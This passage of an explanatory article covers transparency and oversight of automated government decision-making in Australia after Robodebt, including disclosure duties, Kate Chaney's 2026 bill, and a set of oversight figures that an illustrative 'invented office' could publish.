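The 19 agencies may not have been hiding anything, because an agency with authority to automate may not use it. The regulator also didn't ask the agencies, and looked only for what a member of the public could find with simple searches. But one regulatory agency told readers that it didn't use AI in decisions without human oversight, and didn't mention that a program calculated its fees. The statement may have been true, but it wouldn't have helped anyone trying to find out what the agency automated.

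Disclosures can also contain too little detail to help. The health department was one of the four agencies that disclosed, and its aged-care algorithm came into use the following month. The department published some of the calculation rules only on 6 October 2026, about 11 months later. A separate duty has required AI transparency statements since February 2025, but many are hard to find or uninformative, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

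From 10 December 2026, privacy policies must also describe the kinds of decisions that computer programs make and the personal information they use, as techpartner.news' *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026) explains. The cleaner would learn from such a policy that software might decide her renewal, but not how often the software was wrong.

The royal commission had gone further, recommending a common legal framework with a clear path to review and published algorithms that independent experts could examine. It also wanted a body with power to monitor and audit automated decisions, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The government accepted both recommendations but hasn't carried them out. The Attorney-General's Department finished consulting the public on its planned framework in January 2025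 but has given no date for a draft.

On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a private member's bill on automated decisions. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) promises one standard for the whole government, with a human power to override high-risk decisions and a right to fast review. Chaney objects that the government's concession on aged care covers only "clearly incorrect" results, and only in that programme. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) summarises other parts of the bill, including risk assessments before automation, a public register of systems, and reviews and audits by the Ombudsman. Wright's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reports that Chaney also told parliament that automation can free staff for cases that need judgement and empathy.

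The Centre for Public Integrity, an independent research organisation, made similar demands on 5 November in its report *Computer Says No*. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026) describes the report's eight recommendations, which include compulsory audits, a public list of systems and an independent body with power to investigate. The Centre warned that the government risked repeating Robodebt. The House of Representatives was then still considering Chaney's bill. Bills from outside the government seldom become law in Australia, so this one may matter more as pressure on the Attorney-General's Department.

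### Figures an agency could publish

People could learn from a register that a system exists, but they would need regular figures to judge whether review of its decisions works. The invented office already collects most of these figures.

| Figure | Invented office |
|---|---|
| Agent decisions in a month | 10,000 |
| Decisions that an official read before they took effect | 800 |
| Overrides among those | 200 |
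| Errors in the random sample of unflagged decisions | 12 of 400, or 3% (interval 1.7% to 5.2%) |
| Planted errors that reviewers caught | 28 of 40 |
| People whom the latest look-back found and repaid | 92 |

The office should publish these figures together, because any one of them could mislead. For example, the 200 overrides may reassure a reader who doesn't know how many errors got through without a flag. The office should also publish its definition of an error, since counting defensible decisions as errors would raise the count from 12 to 20. Separate figures for awards that the agent cut or ended would matter most to claimants, and figures for different groups would show whether one group is affected by more of the mistakes.

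For each look-back, the office could also record how long the fault went unnoticed and how long people waited for their money. The Canadian guide suggests that managers track the time to pause an agent, the time to fix a problem and the number of affected cases. If offices published these figures, outsiders could compare how they deal with errors. An office that reports several prompt look-backs may be safer than one that reports none.

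Publishing an error rate or a count of overrides would give fraudsters little help, though officials may worry that openness will help people cheat, and that could justify keeping the exact flag threshold secret. A more serious danger is that managers will pressure reviewers to produce good numbers, as the accuracy rate at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals suggests. An ombudsman or auditor could guard against this by relabelling 50 of the sampled files each year and publishing the disagreements.
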